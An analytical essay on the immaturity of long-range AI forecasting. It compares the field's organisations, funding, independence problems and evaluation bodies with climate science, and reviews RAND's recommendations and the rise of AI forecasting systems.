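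Specialists in politics may not do better. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, more than 80% of foreign policy experts thought that by 2035 AI governance would be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. 46% thought only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced systems, while 54% thought dozens of states and other groups would. More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, and nobody can forecast the date of such an accident by extending a trend.

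Economic forecasts also depend on which policies governments choose. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported guaranteeing a job to any adult who wanted one. A forecaster who assumed that governments would follow economists' advice could be badly wrong about employment, even with a good model of AI.

According to Nardo, the AI Futures Project treats the political response as an input to its model rather than trying to predict it. Climate scientists treat emissions policy the same way, but they have a shared set of published scenarios, so different teams can at least make the same assumptions.

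## Who does long-run AI forecasting now

Small nonprofits do most long-run AI forecasting and much of the measurement it depends on. They do different jobs, and only some of them publish dates for AGI or similar milestones.

| Organisation | What it mainly produces | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data on computing power, models and benchmarks | Donors, above all Coefficient Giving |
| METR | Time horizons and assessments of AI companies | Donors, but not AI companies |
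| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panels and forecasting tournaments | Philanthropic grants |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and the AI Futures Model | Donations |
| AI Impacts | Surveys of AI researchers | Philanthropic grants |
| Metaculus | A public forecasting website covering many subjects | Grants and tournament sponsors |
| Forethought | Research on how fast AI could advance and what would follow | Philanthropic grants |
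| RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Policy research | RAND's own income and donors |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests of current models | Taxpayers |

Epoch AI supplies much of the data that other forecasters use. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*, a page that compiles figures from other sources, lists 34 staff and a database of more than 3,200 AI models. Epoch AI (2026) reported over a hundred publications in 2025 and more than $10 million raised. Most of that money probably came from a single $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from the same donor in 2026, including $22.7 million in October.

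METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). It mostly measures what AI can do now, though it has also run a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Its listed donors include several foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute, and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

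Bylines give a rough idea of the size of some of the other groups. The first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has more than ten authors, AI Impacts' 2023 survey has nine, and *AI 2027* has five. These counts include outside contributors and leave out support staff.

Metaculus gets its forecasts from the public, and more than 1,100 people entered its tournament in spring 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for AGI milestones of the kind Metaculus tracks have gone from about 50 years away to about five. A website can update such a forecast every day, but the forecast comes without a shared explanation of why it changed.

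The government institutes test existing models for dangerous abilities and rarely forecast decades ahead. RAND's centre covers security and biotechnology as well as AI.

Epoch AI and METR together employ about 70 people. By the IPCC's count, 234 authors wrote its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, citing more than 14,000 papers and handling 78,007 reviewer comments. Those authors were volunteers with jobs elsewhere, chosen from a much larger profession. Staff numbers understate AI forecasting somewhat, since economists and computer scientists at universities contribute to it part-time, but on any plausible estimate of their contribution it is still much smaller than climate science.

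### Why RAND's reviewers call the infrastructure immature

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting with the early days of climate projection, when researchers knew the stakes were high but understood the underlying processes poorly. They found that AI forecasting lacks resolved AGI forecasts for checking calibration, lasting benchmarks, up-to-date knowledge of what the newest models can do, and independent tests of the models that influence policy.

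They consider the shortage of independent testing especially serious. One person or team usually builds each influential model, and few others build rival versions or adapt the original. The inputs can also be so uncertain that the model changes few minds. Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, for example, span several orders of magnitude, so the same model may give a late date to someone who starts with a high estimate and an early date to someone who starts with a low one.

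People do check some of this work. The critic titotal found faults in the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, Fithian reanalysed METR's time-horizon data, and Adamczewski recalculated the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts links to Adamczewski's reanalysis and code from its home page. But Sarma and colleagues are right that nobody does this systematically. Each check happened because somebody took an interest, whereas climate modellers who join CMIP agree to run a common set of experiments. Carbon Brief counted about 100 models from 49 groups in CMIP's previous round.

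Much of the literature also appears outside academic journals, on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and forecasting sites. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, but only in October 2025, two years after the researchers had answered the questions. AI had improved a great deal by then, so forecasters have a good reason to publish online first. Online critics often respond within days and can be very thorough, but no editor makes the forecaster answer them, and mistakes that nobody happens to notice stay in the text.

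AI forecasters also have no common training. As Karnofsky observed, no obvious credential makes someone an expert, and that is still true. Forecasters come from computer science, economics, psychology and philosophy, and some hold university posts in those subjects, including Philip Tetlock, a professor of psychology, and Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science. A student can take a doctorate in climate science and then apply for posts in it, but one who wants to forecast transformative AI has to qualify in another subject.

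Common standards have begun to appear for organisations that test AI models. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* follows one called AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish and apply a policy on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 governs evaluators' conduct but not their choice of tests. Forecasters have no equivalent standard for what a published timeline must contain, such as a definition of the milestone or a full probability distribution.

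Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, whose members don't agree on what counts as evidence or even on which questions to ask. The dispute over how much METR's time horizon reveals about real work supports this, because more measurements of the same kind would not settle it.

The four researchers used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 to draft their review from outlines, and they directed, checked and revised the text themselves. The drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. Each researcher checked every reference in the final manuscript. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that several models might share the same blind spots.

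The review still contains some errors, including the claim that AI Impacts' definition of full automation requires economic deployment. But its main findings don't depend on trusting a language model, because readers can confirm that few people build the forecasting models and few journals publish the papers. The acknowledgements also show how few people work on the subject. They thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, among others, for comments on a review that discusses their own work. Narayanan disagrees strongly with Kokotajlo, so the review at least received comments from both sides.

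### What METR saw at Anthropic

Much of the evidence forecasters most need is inside AI companies. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company has, but they can't see its unreleased models or how much of its research those models do. In November 2026, METR assessed Anthropic in an attempt to get that evidence to outsiders.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR investigated the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team studied internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

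METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up applies to well-defined tasks. Lorica reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. An outside researcher would need the data to try other analyses.

Staff surveys are a weak substitute for that data. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools but thought they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, so the effect on speed may well be different now, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

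The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

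Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious loss for forecasters, because forecasts from the AI Futures Model and most of its rivals depend on whether research will run short of computing power or something else as AI takes over more of the work. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind that finding.

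Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. But that uncertainty is also a reason to let more people see the evidence, since others might find an interpretation that METR and Anthropic missed.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and if its rivals did move faster, the risks METR was assessing could grow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing material was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

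Anthropic's general policy is to let evaluators see safety information that it doesn't publish because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators can publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions.

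In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this arrangement comes too early. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants have agreed on how to keep them. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra thinks they can't develop settled methods if they have to rely on the judgement of a few people with access. Cotra worked at METR at the time but wrote in a personal capacity.

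Climate scientists let anyone download the output of the CMIP models and the main global temperature records. The physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the existing records, founded Berkeley Earth to rebuild them from the original station data. The group found about the same warming. A sceptic of METR's twofold estimate has no way to rebuild it from the original data.

Climate data were not always so open. The University of East Anglia, which helps produce one of the main temperature records, withheld some of its station data until 2011, partly because national weather services had supplied them in confidence. By then, other groups had produced similar records from public data. By contrast, no other group has had comparable access to the evidence behind METR's assessment, which covers one company.

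### Shared donors and former colleagues

METR doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which those companies sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that this is effectively payment, since the tokens are worth millions of dollars and are the companies' main product.

Gyges also objects to METR's ties to AI companies. METR discloses that its staff have close friends at these companies and share an office building with some of their employees. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for, and Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company.

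The facts about METR's ties are more persuasive than the conclusion. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission is harder to answer, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

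Other evaluators handle money differently. Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI companies and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Apollo Research takes the opposite view from METR on payment. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, as an accountant would, but refuses work where the payment depends on the result.

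METR has chosen to rely on donations alone, which makes it harder to hire. Barnes, its founder, explains that it needs people who understand the latest safety research well enough to assess AI companies' arguments, and those people could work for the companies instead. METR must therefore compete with the companies' salaries.

A few donors provide much of the money for this work. Coefficient Giving gave an estimated $400 million for AI safety in 2025, and Longview Philanthropy, another large donor, gave about $60 million. Only some of this money went to forecasting. Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on Good Ventures, its original funder. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. But forecasters whom Coefficient Giving turns down still have few other places to apply.

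This could bias forecasts even if no donor asked for a particular result. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to donate to AI forecasting, and may be more impressed by forecasters who agree with them. Some evidence against a strong effect is that Ege Erdil argued AGI was decades away while working at Epoch AI, which relied heavily on Coefficient Giving. Governments fund most climate research, but the money comes from many governments, which disagree about climate policy.

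People also move between these organisations and AI companies. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before starting the AI Futures Project. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Cotra wrote the biological anchors report at Open Philanthropy and is now at METR. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Such moves help forecasters understand how AI companies work, which is hard to learn from outside. They also mean that many forecasters know the people who check their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters and companies to make the same errors. If so, agreement between Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups would be.

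Several forecasting surveys have asked about scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems weren't told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but people answering the surveys needed to know who had access to them.

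### Bodies that resemble the IPCC

Three bodies bring experts together to assess AI roughly as the IPCC assesses climate research. The closest match is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. Like IPCC authors, the writers summarise published research rather than do their own. Governments can comment on the text, but they don't approve it line by line.

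The report deals mainly with what current AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how developers can reduce them. Its 2026 edition looks ahead to 2030 and describes three plausible courses, in which progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, but it gives no estimate of how likely each is. Readers can learn which futures to prepare for, but the report has no equivalent of climate science's temperature range for 2100.

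AI also changes too fast for an annual report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and needed updates in October and November before the second edition appeared in February 2026. The IPCC can take several years over an assessment because the best estimate of climate sensitivity rarely moves much in that time. By contrast, the AI Futures Project revised its timelines three times between April and November 2026.

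The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Their task is to summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. Like the IPCC, the panel is linked to the UN and must not recommend particular policies, but its mandate doesn't require long-run forecasts.

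Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) takes a longer view. Every five years it appoints a new panel of academics and other specialists to write a report. The first two came out in 2016 and 2021, and the third is due in 2026. The 2016 panel described how AI might affect daily life in a typical North American city by 2030, including transport, health care and education. This is a kind of forecast, and people will be able to compare it with real cities in a few years. But the panel gave few probabilities, so no one can score it the way they could a tournament forecast.

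The 2021 AI100 panel reported on recent progress and open problems a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A government relying only on AI100 would have had to wait until 2026 for the next assessment.

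## How a field could form, and whether to wait for it

Climate science also began without a field of its own. The physicist John Tyndall found in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much doubling it would warm the planet. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring CO2 continuously on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and within a few years his record showed that the concentration was rising. Meteorologists were building computer models of the atmosphere in the same period. Charney's group compared the available models in 1979, and two United Nations bodies set up the IPCC in 1988, thirty years after Keeling's first readings.

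Keeling's record helped people who disagreed about much else, because he measured one quantity the same way for decades. Even that record was vulnerable to a funding cut, which stopped the measurements for about three months in 1964. Forecasters have no measure this steady of what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is probably the closest equivalent, but METR changed its tasks twice in 2026.

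Climate scientists also inherited much from weather forecasting. Governments already paid for weather stations, fast computers and trained meteorologists, because farmers, pilots and armies wanted to know tomorrow's weather. AI forecasters have no existing profession of that size to build on.

### Forecasting technology before AI

Governments and companies wanted forecasts of technology long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In the 1950s, researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, read a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks most. Futures studies and technological forecasting gained academic journals in the late 1960s, and some universities now offer degrees in them.

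Long-range forecasters did not make a habit of scoring their forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, Ross Gruetzemacher and four colleagues wrote that little work existed on how effective long-range forecasting is. They suggested collecting about a thousand old technology forecasts and comparing them with what happened. The Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing other people's, is no substitute for this. It usually brings the answers closer together, but it may not bring them closer to the truth.

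Some technology forecasts have been very accurate. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, held for nearly fifty years. Both forecasts extended a single number with a long and regular history, and nobody has such a number for transformative AI.

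Many people in futures studies would say they never aimed to predict the future. They write scenarios to help organisations prepare for several possible futures. That can be useful, but if a scenario has no probability attached, comparing it with what happened doesn't help anyone decide whom to trust next time.

### Whether the subject suits a university

Karnofsky doubted that forecasting transformative AI is suited to being an academic discipline. He compared it to election forecasting, financial trading and the work of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. GiveWell asks which charity will help people most per dollar, whereas academic development economists ask what causes poverty and what can reduce it. He could not see what kind of institution would be a natural home for AI forecasting.

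GiveWell is the most helpful of the three comparisons because its staff also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence and may never learn whether they were right. But GiveWell can use randomised trials that economists have already run, while AI forecasters have no comparable literature on how much compute a machine needs to match a person.

Karnofsky supplied the main counterexample in a footnote, where he acknowledged that climate science is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting. Climate researchers can combine explanation and forecasting because they use the same models for both. A physicist who improves how a model represents clouds in order to understand them also improves the model's projection for 2100. If someone found a comparable theory of how AI abilities arise, forecasting might become a normal part of AI research.

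A field can be based largely outside universities. Government laboratories and national weather services built many of the leading climate models, including the one from Hansen's group at NASA. Universities train the researchers and publish criticism, while agencies with steady budgets maintain the models. AI forecasting could divide the work similarly, although donors currently fund most of it.

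### The 2020 research agenda

The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted were more optimistic than Karnofsky. They generally agreed that forecasting AI progress was, or with enough effort could be, a well-defined research field. But most of them already worked on forecasting, so they were not a neutral group.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method to choose priorities. They could identify only 32 suitable experts. Fifteen answered the opening questionnaire: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. The organisers merged the answers into lists of questions and methods and invited anonymous discussion, which produced two minor comments. Twelve of the fifteen then rated items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, though most of them skipped some. These are the average ratings for five of the questions:

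| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can researchers best check forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How can forecasts inform decision-makers? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions matter for practical decisions in the near term? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting of AI be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| What are the implications of timelines? | 3.68 | 3.14 |

Between seven and eleven people rated each of these, so small differences in the ratings aren't meaningful. But the experts clearly cared more about checking forecasts than about producing more timelines, and they thought it would be very hard to find out how well long-term forecasting works.

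Some of their ratings look odd in hindsight. They gave forecasting tournaments only 2.99 for importance, yet tournaments and regular panels have since supplied much of the evidence on who forecasts AI well. Only two people rated item response theory, and both gave it a 3. Epoch AI now uses this kind of method to combine benchmarks in its Capabilities Index.

The agenda also proposed a way to make forecasts easier to check. A forecaster could predict the sizes of the largest model and the largest training dataset, then use a stated formula to convert them into a benchmark score, rather than predicting the score directly. If the forecast failed, anyone could see whether the inputs or the formula had been wrong, as with the old climate projections.

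The small number of experts was itself an obstacle. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that badly designed surveys would tire these experts out and make them refuse later surveys, so they advised newcomers to practise on doctoral students.

### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues made eight recommendations in 2026. Five would strengthen forecasting, and the other three concern how governments and others should use it.

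To test influential models, they want outside teams to rebuild Cotra's biological anchors and similar work from scratch, then vary the inputs to see which ones change the forecast date. They also want rival models with different structures, exercises in which people try to construct cases where a forecast fails, and a common record of what each model assumes. Rival models would take longer to build than the common record, which would take little work and would quickly show whether two forecasters disagree about the growth of compute or how much compute a machine needs.

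They also want more conditional questions, which ask what would follow if someone took a particular action. Telling a minister that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help much if the minister can't see whether a new law would raise or lower that chance. Similarly, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argued in 2023 that AI forecasters had mostly asked questions that add to general understanding of the subject, such as how many papers on language processing researchers would post online, and had not tied them to specific decisions. An investor choosing between a start-up and a salaried job, by contrast, knows which probabilities would change the choice.

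Annual reports would be too slow if AI could transform the economy within a few years, so Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that resembles quantitative finance. Analysts would run several statistical models on frequently updated data, including compute spending, private benchmarks, hiring plans and the use of AI inside AI companies. They would then adjust the results using their own knowledge. Governments would agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system that can complete several-week software projects without help. If METR's 50% time horizon keeps doubling at its current rate, it will reach two working weeks early in 2027.

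Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose makers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means after it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. A list of signs still has some value, because officials who have agreed on what to watch for will find it harder to ignore a sign when it appears.

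These proposals would bring AI forecasting closer to climate science mainly in how people check one another's work, but none would supply the missing theory. Sarma and colleagues also suggest recruiting econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might at least notice assumptions that today's small group of forecasters shares.

### AI systems as forecasters

When Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote, only people could forecast world events well, but AI systems now can too. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come partly from data series, such as share prices, and partly from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

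Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the scores. A forecaster who is always certain and right gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. The index can be written as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives these equivalents:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary language models | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
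| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.14 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |

The leading system in July came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several language models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with the system matching superforecasters than outperforming them.

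One weakness of the comparison is that the Institute has to adjust for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists further objections, including that many questions reward access to data more than judgement and that, with so many systems tested, one might pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer. Early in 2026 it also pointed out that superforecasters were far ahead on the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but by July an AI system ranked above them on those questions as well.

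Direct contests don't need the adjustment, and they support the same conclusion. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

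Skilled forecasters have changed their minds too. De Neufville wrote that AI systems could not compete on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he judged them to be close to the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company.

Cheap forecasts of this quality would make several of RAND's proposals practical. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system could answer hundreds of questions about AI every day and answer them again under different assumptions.

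Long-range forecasts are harder to check. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one system whether people will catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. He could not check the answer without waiting until 2040, so he began by comparing it with another forecaster's. Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence that they are right, particularly when they are AI systems that learned from much the same text.

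AI systems might make it possible to test long-range forecasting judgement in a new way, by checking it against known outcomes, much as climate scientists test their models with hindcasts. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2015 and ask it to forecast the following ten years. The model would have much less text to learn from than today's best models, and the developers would have to keep out later information.

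Conditional forecasts are also unproven. In a test about a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a government what to do. Suppose a serious AI accident is more likely in a future where governments pass strict AI laws. The laws might cause accidents, or governments might pass them only when AI already looks dangerous. A government needs to know which explanation is right before it decides. Alexander describes a possible approach in which an AI system forecasts every combination of the relevant conditions, then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations,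 far too many for a human team to forecast.

Nobody can replay history to test the method, so the Institute is trying it on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and run it again many times to see what effect that decision has. Success would be encouraging, though real governments, unlike Freeciv players, face rules that change.

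These systems have forecast AI progress poorly, and it may be their weakest subject, though it is the one where a new field would most want their help. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution in September, which gives the forecast a Brier score of about 0.90.

AI forecasting systems also raise a problem of independence. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are among those that match superforecasters on ForecastBench. A government that used them for AI timelines would be relying on AI companies' products to forecast the companies' own industry. Regular scoring would expose a bias on short-range questions, but a bias in a forecast for 2045 could go unnoticed for years.

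Harford has a different worry, which is that people who buy a finished forecast miss the thinking that goes into making one. Experts and officials who work through a scenario together often learn where their plans are weak. They don't learn this from an $8 forecast unless they read the reasoning and challenge it.

### Too little time, moving definitions and secrecy

Climate science took 30 years, from 1958 to 1988, to reach the founding of the IPCC. If AI forecasting took as long, starting from the 2020 agenda, it would reach the equivalent point in 2050. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey collectively gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research much sooner. By the survey's forecast, the field would be ready about when it was no longer needed, and by the AI Futures Project's, it would be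 decades too late.

The comparison is too pessimistic in some ways. Keeling had to wait years for his trend to show, whereas new AI models give forecasters fresh results every few weeks. Four companies released major models within 25 days while RAND was preparing its review. AI can also do some of the modelling and checking. But a ten-year forecast still can't be scored after two years. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the shortest AI timelines are right, most of what they propose would not mature in time. They recommend it anyway, because building forecasting institutions that prove unnecessary would be a far smaller mistake than lacking them when they are needed.

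Definitions that keep changing are easier to fix. Since before the Charney report, climate scientists have asked how much the planet would warm if CO2 doubled, so anyone can compare the answers from 1979 and 2021. Karnofsky's summary of AI forecasts, by contrast, combined three milestones: HLMI, AI that raises world economic growth to 20–30% a year, and programs that can do virtually any cognitive task. He said he was simplifying.

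A field could settle on a few definitions and keep asking about them even after better ones appeared, as AI Impacts has done with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Judging how close AI is to meeting a definition would still be difficult, because machines improve unevenly. Sarma and colleagues note that an AI system better than people in 80% of subjects could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% requires.

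How much stays secret depends on the companies. Sarma and colleagues ask them to record AI's share of their research in a standard form: how much code AI writes, how many experiments it runs and for how long, and how often it makes mistakes. Companies could keep the figures private for now and share them later with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators. No company has much reason to go first, because the figures could help rivals or attract regulation, so Sarma and colleagues suggest an agreement arranged by the industry or by governments. The standard form matters even if the data stay secret, because figures can't be added into a useful total if each company measures something different.

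### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect AI development. If people believe that very powerful AI is near, investors may pay for computers that speed up its development, or governments may restrict AI companies and delay it.

Moore's law is the best-known case in technology. Gordon Moore made an observation about chips, and the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan. Firms knew their competitors would try to stay on the curve, so they invested enough to stay on it too. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Its long success is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. Some AI trends may work the same way if companies set their budgets to keep up with published curves.

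A self-fulfilling forecast can help people coordinate, as Moore's law did, but it can also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that confident forecasts of human-level AI arriving soon might lead developers to neglect safety in a race to be first. The experts they consulted gave an average importance rating of 4.17 to working out which forecasting data to guard and which to share. But a field that kept its most alarming forecasts secret would lose the outside criticism it needs.

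Climate projections can change emissions too, and many of the people who publish them hope they will. But the warming caused by a given amount of CO2 doesn't depend on the projections, so climate scientists can put human reactions into the scenario and keep the physics separate. AI forecasters can do part of this by stating their assumptions about investment and regulation, as the AI Futures Project now does. If governments then slow AI development, slower progress than predicted would not count against a forecast that assumed no slowdown. Forecasters would need to publish that assumption beforehand, or they could excuse any failed forecast by claiming it had prevented what it predicted.

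### The case for waiting

Karnofsky discussed the lack of experts because he was defending a larger claim, that AI could make this the most important century in history. He set out the sceptic's reply with some sympathy. The sceptic finds the claim wild and thinks it resembles the self-delusion of people who believe they live at a special time. The sceptic adds that ordinary readers can't assess the arguments, and that the people who discuss them are few, similar to one another and rather cut off from everyone else. The sceptic therefore wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

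He agreed that the discussion was too small and insular, but gave three reasons not to wait.

One was time. He feared that transformative AI could resemble a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, in which there are warning signs but they don't fit the patterns that institutions know how to handle. He also imagined a world where greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not exist. In that world, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions.

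Real climate policy gives him some support. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, although the IPCC had said two years earlier that natural variability might explain the warming seen so far. But by then they could consult a field with tested physics and a measured rise in CO2. Their example therefore supports acting before experts are certain, but it is weaker evidence for acting before a field exists.

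His next reason was Cunningham's law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Karnofsky and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, but their own arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote detailed reports and paid for outside reviews. He thought that if people with devastating objections still found the idea too silly to discuss, wider attention was the best way to get them to respond.

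This has partly worked. AI timelines now attract serious and hostile critics, and some have found real errors in the models. But a mistaken forecast famous enough to attract critics will also reach investors and officials, who may act on it before the critics finish checking it. Karnofsky's essay doesn't weigh this drawback of the method.

Karnofsky finally objected to the sceptic's rule itself, because anyone who ignores every idea without an expert consensus will always be late to a new and important problem. He thought people should ask when their standards of evidence would fail them, and accept some risk of fooling themselves to act when it matters most. But believers in many false alarms could say the same. He answered that people should first investigate as far as is practical, and should not dismiss the claim if the missing consensus is the only flaw they find. That is reasonable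 advice for someone with the time and training to investigate, but it is less help to the sceptic he began with, who doesn't trust their own judgement on the subject.

### Two readers check Karnofsky's numbers

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm took up the invitation to look for flaws, checking whether Karnofsky's forecasts followed from the reports he cited. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a plan or argument to find its weak points.

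They fitted curves to three of his sources and combined them in several ways. The results put the chance of transformative AI at 8–25% by 2036, 11–42% by 2060 and 18–80% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures for the same years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two in three. His 2060 figure is above their range, but they still judged it reasonable because two of the three sources had given about 50% for that year and the curves fitted the middle years less well.

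They combined the reports by giving 65% of the weight to Cotra's biological anchors, 30% to a survey of AI researchers and 5% to the report based on minimal information. They set the weights by how narrow each fitted curve was, so more confident reports got more weight. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, and a different weighting method would have changed the result.

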